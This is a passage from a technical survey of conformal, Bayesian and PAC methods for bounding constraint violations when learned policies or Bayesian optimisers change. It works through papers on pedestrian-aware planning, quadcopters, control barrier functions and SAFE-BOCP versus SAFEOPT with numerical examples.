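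They also estimate w_max by the largest weight in a sample of possible actions. This estimate can't exceed the true maximum, so any error makes the rule less cautious. A sample would find the maximum almost immediately in the two-action example, but may easily miss it among the about 10⁴⁸ possible sequences in the sequence-design experiment. In the first round, one could instead use β/ψ, an upper bound on every action's weight, although ψ usually has to be estimated too.

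With these approximations, the bound no longer strictly applies. The evidence that the practical algorithm controls risk comes from experiments.

### Experiments with policy control

The first experiment used three data sets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. In each, the method for selecting the model's next training records favoured those with the most uncertain predictions. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records more likely to violate an artificial constraint, so favouring uncertain records made violations more likely. With α = 0.2, conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the target, while the model's prediction error fell.

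The calibration set started with only about ten records and grew to about 15. With ten equally weighted records, the rule allows at most one violation, so control at this size is encouraging. In some cases, the controlled learner had a lower prediction error than the uncontrolled one, because records that violated the constraint also had noisier labels and avoiding them helped the model.

In the second experiment, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols for a test problem that imitates protein design. A sequence was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. The safe policy had learned from sequences found by a genetic algorithm. Prinster and colleagues then trained it for 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two outputs. They chose this method because it was known to produce many infeasible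 sequences.

More than 80% of the sequences soon became infeasible without control. Conformal policy control made the infeasible share follow the chosen α, and the designs still improved. Setting α above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the optimiser wasted fewer trials. A tolerance of 60% may suit trials in a simulator, but it would be far too high for a constraint that protects people.

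An appendix compares the method with constrained Bayesian optimisation on a two-variable problem. The baseline models the reward with a Gaussian process and the unknown constraint with a classifier. Prinster and colleagues ran it at three temperatures, which control how strongly it favours the most promising points. The baseline violated the constraint in well over 40% of trials, while the version with conformal policy control stayed below the target of α = 0.4 at every temperature. Control gave similar or better rewards.

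This shows that changing the temperature is a poor way to reach a chosen risk level. The baseline had no input for α, so the comparison doesn't show that a Bayesian chance constraint would fail. A fairer test would compare the method with an optimiser that accepts only points with at least a 60% posterior probability of being feasible.

### Observed violations and learned constraints

In all the policy-control experiments, the system observes whether each recorded action violated the constraint. It controls only how often violations occur and does not infer a rule that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. This avoids errors in a learned constraint, but it requires violation labels, which many systems that learn unwritten constraints don't have.

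Data from safe demonstrations alone would be misleading. If an operator discarded the three violations from the 100 actions in the example, every remaining loss would be zero. The search would then accept the new policy without clipping, and its risk would be 24%.

A learned constraint could supply the missing losses, but the guarantee would apply only to violations of the learned constraint. Suppose it detects only half of the true violations, so the second action appears to violate the constraint 15% of the time instead of 30%. With plenty of data and α = 0.1, the search would select β = 4, and the policy would take the second action two thirds of the time. The measured risk would be 10%, which meets the target, but the true risk would be 20%.

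## Recalibrating or widening the bound after each policy update

Conformal policy control needs a probability for every action, which a planner that searches for the best route usually can't supply. Such a planner can keep a safety margin instead, but then the margin and the policy depend on each other. Suppose a car stays at least r metres clear of a pedestrian's predicted path, where r is a conformal threshold for the prediction error. Developers compute r from recorded walks, and the planner uses it to choose a route. The pedestrian reacts to the route, so the prediction errors change and the old r may be too small. If the developers record new walks and recompute r, the route changes again, and so do the errors.

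Developers can avoid this circularity by widening the margin in advance by the largest increase in error that the policy change could cause, or by finishing the policy and then testing it on fresh runs.

### Widening the margin in advance

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which keeps its coverage under limited perturbations of the data. Here the perturbation is the policy update. The score of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. The policy is a planned sequence of control inputs, and the size of a policy change is the largest change in any one input.

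The method assumes that the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would move by at most β_T times the size of the change, where T is the number of time steps. The score can't rise by more than the pedestrian moves, so

new score ≤ old score + β_T × (size of the policy change).

If the old score is at most q in 90% of runs, the new score is at most q plus the widening in at least 90% of runs. With q = 0.40 metres, β_T = 2 and a change of 0.05, the new margin is 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.50 metres.

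A bound based on total variation distance would lower the coverage instead. If every pedestrian stepped exactly 10 centimetres further aside, the old and new paths might have almost nothing in common, which would make that bound useless, even though 10 centimetres of extra margin would be enough.

The planning loop starts with a radius r large enough that the resulting policy is known to be safe. In each episode, the developers run the current policy n times and compute the threshold q from the recorded scores, using the Hoeffding correction so that the guarantee has the PAC form. They then compute a new radius, plan again with it, and start the next episode.

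The difficulty is that the widening depends on the new policy, which the planner can't compute until it has the new radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that covers its own widening, which means solving the planning problem many times. A cheaper one assumes that the policy changes by at most L_U for each metre of radius. With κ = β_T × L_U, the new radius r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

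If q is below the current radius r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation with six quadcopters, the first radius r was 8 metres, the measured threshold q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. If q is above r, the smallest solution is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), provided κ is below 1. With the same κ, r = 1.0 metres and q = 1.1 metres give a radius of 1.25 metres, so a shortfall of 10 centimetres widens the margin by 25 centimetres.

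### Finding the sensitivity constant

The constant β_T comes from limits on how strongly each agent's next state depends on the current states and inputs. Let X stand for the car, Y for the pedestrian and U for the car's input. L_YX, for example, limits how far the pedestrian's next state moves for each unit of change in the car's state. Then

A_T = L_XU × (1 + L_XX + … + L_XX^(T−1)),

β_T = (L_YX × A_T + L_YU) × (1 + L_YY + … + L_YY^(T−1)).

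A_T limits how far the car's path can move. The second sum describes how a small difference in the pedestrian's position grows with each step. This growth is exponential if L_YY exceeds 1.

The constant can be large, as in the same paper's simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away from the car over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, more strongly when the car is close. If the two never come closer than 0.8 metres, L_YX is about 0.076 and L_YY about 1.076, which makes β_T about 190. A change of 0.05 metres per second in the car's velocity would then widen the margin by more than nine metres. Without a minimum distance, no finite constant exists, because the direction of the pedestrian's reaction jumps when the two positions coincide.

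According to the paper, the formula can be far too conservative, and an estimate from data can be used instead. Developers compute policies for a grid of radii, compare the resulting paths and take the steepest change between any two. Under some conditions on the data, this estimate is an upper bound with probability 1 − δ_β, and the confidence in the safety guarantee falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β.

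This works best in a simulator, which can replay the same random intentions under two policies, because that is impossible with a real pedestrian. The grid also includes small radii, so outside a simulator the developers would have to try policies before knowing they are safe.

### Whether the margins settle

The loop should end at a radius r* that equals the threshold its own policy produces. The paper proves convergence for κ below 1/3 if the sampling error in the thresholds vanishes. If that error is at most C, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*, which is 10C for κ = 0.3.

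The quadcopter simulation used κ = 0.6, so this theorem doesn't cover it, but its radius still settled near one metre. The update rule suggests why. With exact thresholds and any κ below 1, a radius below r* jumps to r* or above in one step. Each step from above r* closes at least (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) of the gap, which is 25% for κ = 0.6. The theorem's stricter condition is needed for the worst case, in which sampling errors keep pushing the radius below r*.

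Each episode's guarantee can fail with probability δ. With δ = 0.05, the union bound gives no guarantee for 20 episodes together, because the failure probabilities add up to 1. Lowering δ to 0.0025 gives 95% confidence that all 20 guarantees hold. With 1,000 runs per episode and α = 0.1, this raises the threshold only from the 939th smallest score to the 955th.

### Experiments with cars and quadcopters

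In the car simulation, the predictor ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car. With widening, the radius settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When the planner used each new threshold without widening it, coverage dropped to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the radius stabilised. Two rules that computed the threshold only once ended with a radius of about 0.54 and coverage near zero.

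These figures show that the policy-induced shift can be severe, but they measure how often the pedestrian stays within the radius, not how often the car hits anyone. The simulated pedestrians move away from the car, so many of those who leave the predicted path are probably moving out of danger.

In the quadcopter simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others. Its radius shrank from 8 to 1.02 metres by the fifth update, and its reward rose from 1.6 to 2.68. No collisions occurred under any of the four rules tested, including those without widening, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce excess caution, but not that widening prevents accidents.

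The threshold for five quadcopters also lacks a full justification. The experimenters computed a 90% threshold for each quadcopter and used the largest. Each quadcopter can still exceed it in up to 10% of runs, so all five are guaranteed to stay within it together in only at least 50% of runs. Scoring each run by its largest error over all five would avoid this problem. The measured coverage still stayed above 90%.

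### Control barrier functions

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to control barrier functions. A barrier function is at least zero at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. At each moment, the controller picks the input closest to the desired one, choosing only from inputs that keep the function from falling too fast, so the system never leaves the safe set. The controller relies on a model of the dynamics, and the margin r allows for the model's error. Each run's score is its largest model error.

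Their first example shows that a margin can make a safe system unsafe. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above zero. In the model, x rises at rate u, but in reality it falls at rate (1 + x)u. A calibration policy that always sets u to −0.3 is safe in every run because x keeps rising. Over runs of two time units, the 90% quantile of the model error is 1.34. A barrier controller that uses this quantile as its margin starts with u between 0.84 and 1.34. This would raise x if the model were right, but in reality x falls and every run leaves the safe set. The same controller would have been safe with no margin.

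A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but it shows that a wider margin can be less safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the same widening and update rule as the earlier method, but theirs can start from an unsafe policy. They also prove that the widening may depend on the calibration data, which matters because the new policy depends on that data too.

They tested it on a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using 200 calibration runs per episode and κ = 0.3. The margin fell from 2.75 to 2.38 within about two episodes. The model error stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. That rate was 87.2% when the controller used each new threshold without widening and 66.8% when it kept the first threshold.

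Much of the excess coverage probably comes from the Hoeffding correction. With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, the correction sets the threshold at the 198th smallest score, while the exact Beta calculation would allow the 188th. All three methods avoided every obstacle, so this experiment doesn't show a safety benefit from widening the bound.

### Separate bounds for separate regions

A single sensitivity constant for a whole run has to cover the run's most sensitive situation. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the possible situations into regions and calibrates each one separately. Its controller replans at every step, using a neural network to predict how a pedestrian will respond to the planned inputs.

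A new policy changes how often each situation occurs, even within a region. Wang and colleagues assume that the prediction-error distributions in two situations differ, in total variation distance, by at most L_R times the distance between the situations. The shift within a region of diameter D is therefore at most L_R × D, and the method raises the quantile level by that amount. If the allowed failure rate is 10%, L_R is 0.1 per metre and D is 0.5 metres, the controller uses the 95% quantile instead of the 90% one. L_R × D must stay below the allowed failure rate, so a region one metre across would be too large in this example.

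This assumption links each situation to its neighbours, so the bound holds even if the planner always picks the worst situation in a region. But small regions need a lot of data, because a situation includes the states of both agents and the planned inputs. If each agent's position and velocity in the plane take four numbers, halving the diameter of every region multiplies the number of regions by about 2⁸ = 256, before counting the inputs. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, not to the whole trip.

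The margin now jumps whenever a plan crosses into another region, which ordinary optimisation methods can't handle. The controller therefore fixes the margins, optimises the plan, and then looks up the margins for the regions where the new plan lies. If the plan violates the new margins, the controller returns to the previous plan, which satisfied its own margins. In simulated driving with several pedestrians, success rates exceeded 99.5%, and average speeds were higher than with the comparison methods.

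Wang and colleagues admit that the gradual-change assumption can fail at an intersection, where a pedestrian may switch abruptly from yielding to crossing. The constant β_T has the same problem, because a tiny policy change that slows the car slightly could make someone decide to cross, which would change that person's position by several metres.

Other shifts are unrelated to the policy. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) handles shifts that depend on an observed quantity, such as traffic density, by calibrating on synthetic data for that quantity's current value.

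### Testing the finished policy on fresh runs

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) finish the policy, run it from new starting states and count the failures, instead of predicting the effect of a policy change.

Tabbara and colleagues' policy switches between an ordinary controller and a learned safety controller. A learned value function estimates the smallest safety margin the safety controller would reach from each state. Conformal calibration subtracts a correction for overestimates from this value, and the safety controller takes over when the corrected value of the next state is zero or less. They collected the calibration data without this correction, so the final policy encounters different states, and they acknowledge that the first guarantee may not hold.

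They tested five value functions in a simulation of a car overtaking on a highway with oncoming traffic. The ordinary controller alone violated the constraints in 46% of 50 trials. Each row of the table also covers 50 trials, with α = 0.06.

| Value function | Conformal correction | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

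The violation rate rises with the correction. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large correction activates the safety controller too early, in states that were rare in its training. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the table, is that a value function with large errors needs a large correction and also comes with a poor safety controller.

An ensemble of all five had violations in 4% of trials. It lets the ordinary controller continue if any of the five corrected values is positive, so its decision depends on the highest one. Each correction allows a 6% error rate, so the chance that at least one of the five values is too high could be up to 30%. This is another reason to test the finished policy as a whole.

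### What the Beta statement means

Tabbara and colleagues' theorem states that if the finished policy fails in k of N independent fresh runs, its probability of staying safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. This can't be literally true as a conformal statement, because a given policy's probability of staying safe is fixed and only k varies from test to test. The Beta distribution for conformal coverage applies when the user fixes the threshold's rank before seeing the data, but in their proof Tabbara and colleagues choose the rank after counting the failures.

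The formula is still useful as a confidence bound, because the 5% quantile of Beta(N − k, k + 1) is the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard lower confidence limit for a proportion. With 300 runs and no failures, the limit is 0.05^(1/300), or just over 99%, by the same calculation as for a plan that passes in 59 environments. One failure in 300 lowers it to 98.4%, and the ensemble's two failures in 50 trials would give a limit of only 88%.

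The rest of the distribution has no such interpretation. With no failures in 300 runs, the distribution's 95% quantile is 99.98%, but the data can't rule out a policy that never fails.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior on p would get a slightly different posterior, Beta(N − k + 1, k + 1). Tabbara and colleagues' version corresponds to a prior proportional to 1/p, which gives more weight to unsafe policies and doesn't integrate to a finite number. The difference hardly matters with 300 runs, but only the Bayesian can claim a 95% probability that this particular policy is at least 99% safe.

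The policy must be final before the test begins, because revising it until some version passes would invalidate the bound. Splitting the 5% over 20 planned tests raises the number of runs each test requires without failure from 299 to 597.

### What each method costs

Widening also needs new runs in every episode, but these runs use a policy that already has a guarantee, whereas a fresh test exposes people or equipment to an untested policy. If the untested policy fails 4% of the time, 300 runs will include about 12 failures. Running the test in a simulator avoids this harm, but the bound then applies only to the simulator.

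A fresh test needs no sensitivity constant because it measures the new policy's failure rate directly, however sharply people react to that policy. If the developers widen the old bound instead, a constant that is too small makes the guarantee false, and they find out only after running the new policy.

Developers can combine recalibration and widening. Widening requires runs of the current policy to set the next threshold, and developers can use the same runs to measure how often that policy violates the constraint. If 1,000 runs contain no violation, then with 95% confidence the policy violates the constraint in at most 0.3% of runs, whether or not the sensitivity constant was right.

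### Replacing the known safety function with an inferred constraint

None of these papers calibrates a learned constraint. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* and Wang and colleagues calibrate motion predictors, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrate the error of a dynamics model, and Tabbara and colleagues calibrate a value function. In all of them, a known formula, such as a minimum distance between two vehicles, determines whether a run was safe.

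For the indoor quadcopter, the prediction error would have to become f(x) − y, the learned speed limit minus the true one, and β_T would need a new factor. Suppose an update moves the flight path by at most 0.1 metres. If the learned limit changes by at most 0.5 metres per second for each metre of distance, and the true limit by at most 1.5, the score can rise by up to 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2 metres per second. Developers can compute the first rate from f, but they have to assume the second, which describes how quickly people's tolerance changes from place to place. Choosing a length-scale for a Gaussian process also involves an assumption about that rate. That rate may be infinite at a doorway. People may also become more or less tolerant after watching the new policy, which would require a further term.

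Setting each new threshold also requires knowing the true limits in flights under the current policy. Whether a flight was stopped shows only whether the quadcopter exceeded the limit, not what the limit was. Finding the limit would require increasing the speed until the person objects, which means causing violations on purpose.

Widening wouldn't work for Feldman and colleagues' region of suspected unsafe states. After a small policy change, a system that used to stop in front of an obstacle can stop at its corner instead, or not stop at all, so the next error state can be far from the old one.

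A fresh test is easier to adapt because it needs only a yes-or-no label for each run. A person watches the finished policy and stops any flight that becomes unacceptable, which also limits the harm. Each stop counts as a failure. The labels should come from someone whose limits the constraint is supposed to capture, such as a person who works in the hall, and not from the learned constraint itself.

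Human labels have errors too. If the labeller notices only half of the violations, 300 flights without a stop support 98% safety instead of 99%. If each flight lasts a minute, watching 597 flights after each of 20 policy updates takes about 200 hours. Developers can't use labels from earlier policies to test a new one unless they can reweight them by likelihood ratios.

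## Online conformal prediction compared with Gaussian process safe sets

A system that is still searching for a good policy can adjust its safety margin after every trial, instead of relying on a fresh test of the finished policy. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) do this with the SAFE-BOCP algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. They compare it with SAFEOPT, a 2015 algorithm that uses a formula to fix its margin before the search begins.

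Both algorithms try one candidate solution x at a time and measure its reward and its safety value q(x), which is negative if the solution is unsafe. For the quadcopter, x could be a controller setting and q(x) the person's speed limit minus the speed at which the quadcopter flew. The search starts from at least one solution that the developers know to be safe. After each trial, both algorithms fit a Gaussian process to the measurements of q and accept a solution only if

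μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0.

The safe set consists of the starting solutions and the accepted ones. The acceptance test is the pointwise chance constraint that Chou and colleagues used with demonstrations, with the sign reversed and β in place of z. Both algorithms next try the most uncertain accepted solution that could either be the best or enlarge the safe set. The two algorithms differ only in how they set β, so comparing them isolates the effect of the margin.

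### SAFEOPT's margin

SAFEOPT is designed to avoid all violations with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs an upper bound B on the constraint's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions built by adding up kernel-shaped bumps. The norm is larger for functions that are taller or steeper.

A constraint q that changes from clearly safe to clearly unsafe over a short distance has a large norm. Suppose q is 1 at one solution and −1 at another, and the kernel gives the two a correlation of ρ. The norm of q is then at least √(2/(1 − ρ)), which is about 1.4 if the solutions are far apart and ρ is 0, and 10 if they are close together and ρ is 0.98.

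Without measurement noise, the true value q(x) differs from μ(x) by at most the norm times σ(x). Setting β = B thus ensures that every accepted solution is safe. With noise of standard deviation σ_q, SAFEOPT uses

β = B + 4σ_q √(γ + 1 − ln δ),

where γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given about q.

This guarantee is frequentist rather than Bayesian, even though it uses a Gaussian process. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the constraint is fixed and that the probability comes only from measurement noise in the data. Without noise, the guarantee is deterministic. The assumption about B replaces the prior, and the guarantee fails if B is too small.

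### Why nobody knows the norm

An engineer may know how fast a quantity can change, but not its RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Formulas that use the function's values at a finite number of points give only lower bounds, because the function could be steep between those points. Developers can't find the bound B by trial and error, since even the first trial has to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice if their safety depends on a bound on the norm.

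In practice, developers have set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with δ set to 1%. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their alternative, which doesn't use the norm for safety.

| Margin | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
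|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate over the 100 functions is below the permitted 1%, but on one function 13.4% of runs had a violation. SAFEOPT's guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, though someone who regards the functions as draws from a prior might accept the low average. Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't work either, because at twice the true norm two thirds of runs never get started.

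LoSBO assumes a limit L on how fast q can change and a limit E on the noise. After measuring a value y at one solution, it accepts every solution within a distance of (y − E)/L. Engineers can interpret L much more easily than a norm. But in the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, so the table doesn't show how LoSBO performs when the guess for L is wrong.

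Two other algorithms still use the norm but estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) also treats the norm as a local quantity, which allows less cautious exploration where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm. Estimating the norm still requires an assumption about the unmeasured parts of the function.

### A margin that follows the errors

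SAFE-BOCP uses feedback instead of B. The idea comes from online conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method makes a series of predictions and learns after each one whether the prediction set contained the true value. It runs ordinary conformal prediction at an error level α_t, which it updates by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

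Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target, and γ is now a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the error level by 0.0045, which widens the next set. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

If the level falls below zero, the method returns every possible value and can't miss, so the level never falls below −γ. After T predictions with M misses, the level is α₁ + γ(αT − M). Since this is at least −γ,

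M ≤ αT + 1 + α₁/γ.

Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the method makes at most 21 more misses than the target allows. For 1,000 predictions, that means at most 121 misses, compared with the target of 100.

The argument requires no assumptions about where the data come from. It would hold even if an opponent picked each case after seeing the prediction set, so it also holds under policy-induced shift. In tests on the volatility of 12 stocks, Gibbs and Candès found that a fixed error level clearly failed for several, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive level kept coverage near 90% over each two-year window.

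*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the online guarantee as weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A useless method could meet this guarantee. For example, a method that repeatedly returns the set of all possible values nine times and then the empty set once has 90% coverage without looking at the data.

### Fifty trials with a 10% target

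SAFE-BOCP applies this idea to β. It keeps a running offset Δ, which rises after a violation and falls after a safe trial:

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η(err_t − a).

Here, η is the step size and a is an internal violation rate. The algorithm sets β so that a standard normal variable lies between −β and β with probability Δ. For Δ = 0.95, β is 1.96. If Δ is zero or negative, β is zero and the algorithm uses only the mean μ. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite and only the starting solutions remain. These are safe, so no violation can occur until Δ falls below 1 again.

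To bound the number of violations, consider the last one, at trial s. The offset must have been below 1 at that point, so fewer than (1 − Δ₁)/η + a(s − 1) violations came before it. Counting the last one and using s ≤ T,

number of violations < 1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η + a(T − 1).

The algorithm sets a so that the right-hand side equals αT. With 50 trials, a step size of 2, a target of 10% and an initial offset of zero, this requires 5 = 1 + 0.5 + 49a, so a is about 7.1%. The inequality is strict, so at most four violations can occur in 50 trials, or 8%.

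In this example, a violation raises the offset by 1.86 and a safe trial lowers it by 0.14. If the first trial is a violation, the next seven can use only the starting solutions. The ninth uses β = 1.47. If every trial with a finite β were a violation, the violations would occur at trials 1, 9, 23 and 37. The violation rate would be 22% after nine trials, 13% after 23 and 11% after 37, and would stay within the target only from trial 40.

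The algorithm takes more risk as safe trials accumulate. After 46 safe trials the offset is −6.6, so β would stay at zero even if all four remaining trials were violations.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any target above zero, but it can't hold for very small targets. The first trial may be a violation, and one violation in 50 trials is already a rate of 2%.

### Noisy measurements

Measurement noise can make an unsafe solution look safe. The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a trial as a violation whenever the measurement falls below a positive threshold ω. This threshold is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise stays below it in all T trials. When it does, every real violation produces a measurement below ω and is counted.

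With 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the probability that noise exceeds ω in any one trial must be at most 0.42%. If the noise is Gaussian, ω is about 2.6 standard deviations. The guarantee becomes a PAC-style statement that, with probability at least 90% over the noise, the violation rate for the whole run is at most α.

The published proof assumes that trials at the starting solutions never count as violations, but noise can also push their measurements below ω. The conclusion still holds because these false violations only raise the offset, which makes the algorithm more cautious.

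Developers who don't know the noise distribution can estimate it from samples, but this takes a lot of data. In the example, the estimate must be accurate to within 0.42 percentage points. Under the inequality that Zhang and colleagues use, reaching that accuracy with 99% confidence would require about 130,000 noise samples.

### Experiments with a wrong model

The synthetic experiments use a constraint with one input and an RKHS norm of 1.69. Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithms with the correct kernel and with one whose length-scale was three times too long, which makes the Gaussian process prior too smooth.

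In the first test, each run had 50 noise-free trials, and SAFE-BOCP's target violation rate was 30%. Both algorithms used the wrong kernel, and SAFEOPT's norm bound B was set to the true norm under the correct kernel. SAFEOPT aims for zero violations, but its violation rate was above 30% for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its target throughout. It also reached 97.5% of the best possible reward by trial 20, while SAFEOPT reached 94.5% at trial 25.

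A second test varied B, with 20 trials and a target violation rate of 10%. With the correct kernel and a B at least as large as the norm, SAFEOPT had no violations and reached about 83% of the best reward, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP. When B was too small or the kernel was wrong, SAFEOPT exceeded the target violation rate, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within it. With the wrong kernel, SAFE-BOCP reached 87.5% of the best reward, and SAFEOPT found better solutions only by violating the constraint.

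With 20 trials and the same step size, SAFE-BOCP's internal rate is 2.6%, which allows one violation per run. If that violation comes in the first trial, SAFE-BOCP can use only the starting solution in the other 19.

With noisy measurements, Zhang and colleagues set SAFEOPT's B to ten times the norm. Under the correct kernel, both algorithms met their targets, and their rewards differed by at most five percentage points. Under the wrong kernel, even this large B let SAFEOPT meet its target only when the noise variance was at least 0.1, because more noise widens its margin.

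The true norm was unknown for the real-world problems, so SAFEOPT used B = 3. The first task was to recommend 100 films to each of ten users, with a rating below 4 out of 5 counting as a violation. SAFEOPT recommended some films rated below 4 despite its target of zero violations, while SAFE-BOCP met every target violation rate it was given. The second task was to choose the temperature and acidity of a simulated chemical reaction in 50 noisy trials. SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, while SAFEOPT met its target only when the noise was large.

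### The whole run and the next trial

SAFE-BOCP needs neither exchangeability nor a correct prior. It doesn't need the probability of every action either, unlike conformal policy control, which Prinster and colleagues also tested on Bayesian optimisation. But SAFE-BOCP permits some violations and gives no probability that the next trial will violate the constraint. In the 50-trial example, the next trial could be certain to violate it whenever β is finite.

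Fiedler and colleagues point out that SAFEOPT is meant for cases where a single violation could destroy a robot or harm a patient, and a 10% violation rate would be unacceptable there. The violation rate also gives a slight violation the same weight as a fatal one. Limiting it may still be enough for film recommendations.

SAFE-BOCP's theorem also does not cover the solution the algorithm finally recommends. After the last trial, the algorithm picks the solution in the final safe set with the highest cautious estimate of reward, which it may never have tried. SAFEOPT's guarantee covers its final choice, provided B is large enough. If measurements are noise-free, developers using SAFE-BOCP can avoid the problem by deploying the best solution that has already passed a trial.

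The proof uses only one fact about the Gaussian process, that an infinite β leaves only solutions known to be safe. It would therefore also apply to a constraint learned from demonstrations, as long as the constraint has an adjustable margin and the system has a safe fallback. A person could watch each quadcopter flight and stop it when it becomes unacceptable, and each stop would widen the margin. A wrong kernel would then make the search less efficient without affecting the guarantee. However, someone has to judge every trial, and the bound doesn't cover violations they miss.

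### Stricter budgets and unobserved constraints

Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, studies the drawbacks of staying within a target miss rate at every step, not just at the end. With a 10% target, no miss is allowed before the tenth prediction, so the first nine sets must contain every possible value. A planner like SAFE-BOCP would therefore have to use nine trials on the starting solutions.

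The extra caution makes the prediction sets larger even if the method knows the distribution of the data exactly, since bad luck can use up the budget. Liu measures this excess as the total extra size of the sets, compared with the best sets that meet the target only on average. If the method has to keep the expected excess low at every point up to trial T, the smallest achievable excess grows in proportion to T^(1/3). A run 1,000 times as long then has about ten times the total excess, so the excess per trial becomes very small in long runs.

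SAFE-BOCP also has to observe the true constraint value after each trial. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, require that a new drug not do much worse than the standard treatment would have done for the same patient, an outcome nobody can observe. Their method uses split conformal prediction to put an upper bound on that outcome, then runs SAFE-BOCP as if the bound were the true value. If the bound may be too low in 1% of cases and the overall target is 5%, the search must aim for about 4%.

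This requires the calibration data to resemble the new patients, after reweighting if necessary, which is an assumption that SAFE-BOCP avoids. Avery and colleagues state in a theorem that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Their argument relies on Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which limits only the share of violations over the whole run, so it supports a limit on the expected share but not on the risk to each patient. In Avery and colleagues' experiments on a simulated reaction and film ratings, the violation rate stayed below the target, and most of the violations the method counted weren't real. They warn that controlling the violation rate isn't enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

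*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses online conformal prediction to decide when a learned safety controller should take over from an ordinary one. In the long run, at most a fraction α of the ordinary controller's actions lead to states whose safety value is too low. The method can't bound actual failures the way SAFE-BOCP does, because the safety value comes from a learned model and the safety controller has no guarantee of its own. SAFE-BOCP's bound depends on a fallback that never fails.

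### Comparing Bayesian, conformal and PAC bounds

No study appears to compare Bayesian, conformal and PAC bounds on the same learned constraint. The available comparisons each cover two of these approaches.

The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes experiments comparing Bayesian and conformal prediction intervals on artificial data. When the data matched the prior, the Bayesian intervals were valid and slightly narrower than the conformal ones. As the match worsened, the Bayesian intervals stayed narrow but lost their validity, while the conformal ones stayed valid but widened. SAFEOPT's failures under a wrong kernel resemble the Bayesian intervals' loss of validity. SAFE-BOCP kept its guarantee, as the conformal intervals did, but in the noise-free test with 20 trials it found slightly better solutions under the wrong kernel than under the correct one.

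The closest comparison of conformal and PAC bounds is Farid and colleagues' toy problem, in which many individual conformal predictors missed a target that they met on average. According to *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, keeping the miss rate of a warning system below ε requires on the order of 1/ε unsafe examples with conformal prediction and 1/ε² with a standard PAC analysis. For a 1% miss rate, that suggests about 100 examples with conformal prediction and 10,000 with the PAC analysis.

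Most of this gap comes from the inequality used in the standard analysis. If the warning threshold is the most extreme of n independent scores, the exact Beta calculation shows that 299 scores are enough for a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. A PAC guarantee therefore needs about three times as much data as the marginal one, rather than a hundred times as much.

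## Testing a trained policy against a cost model learned from human feedback

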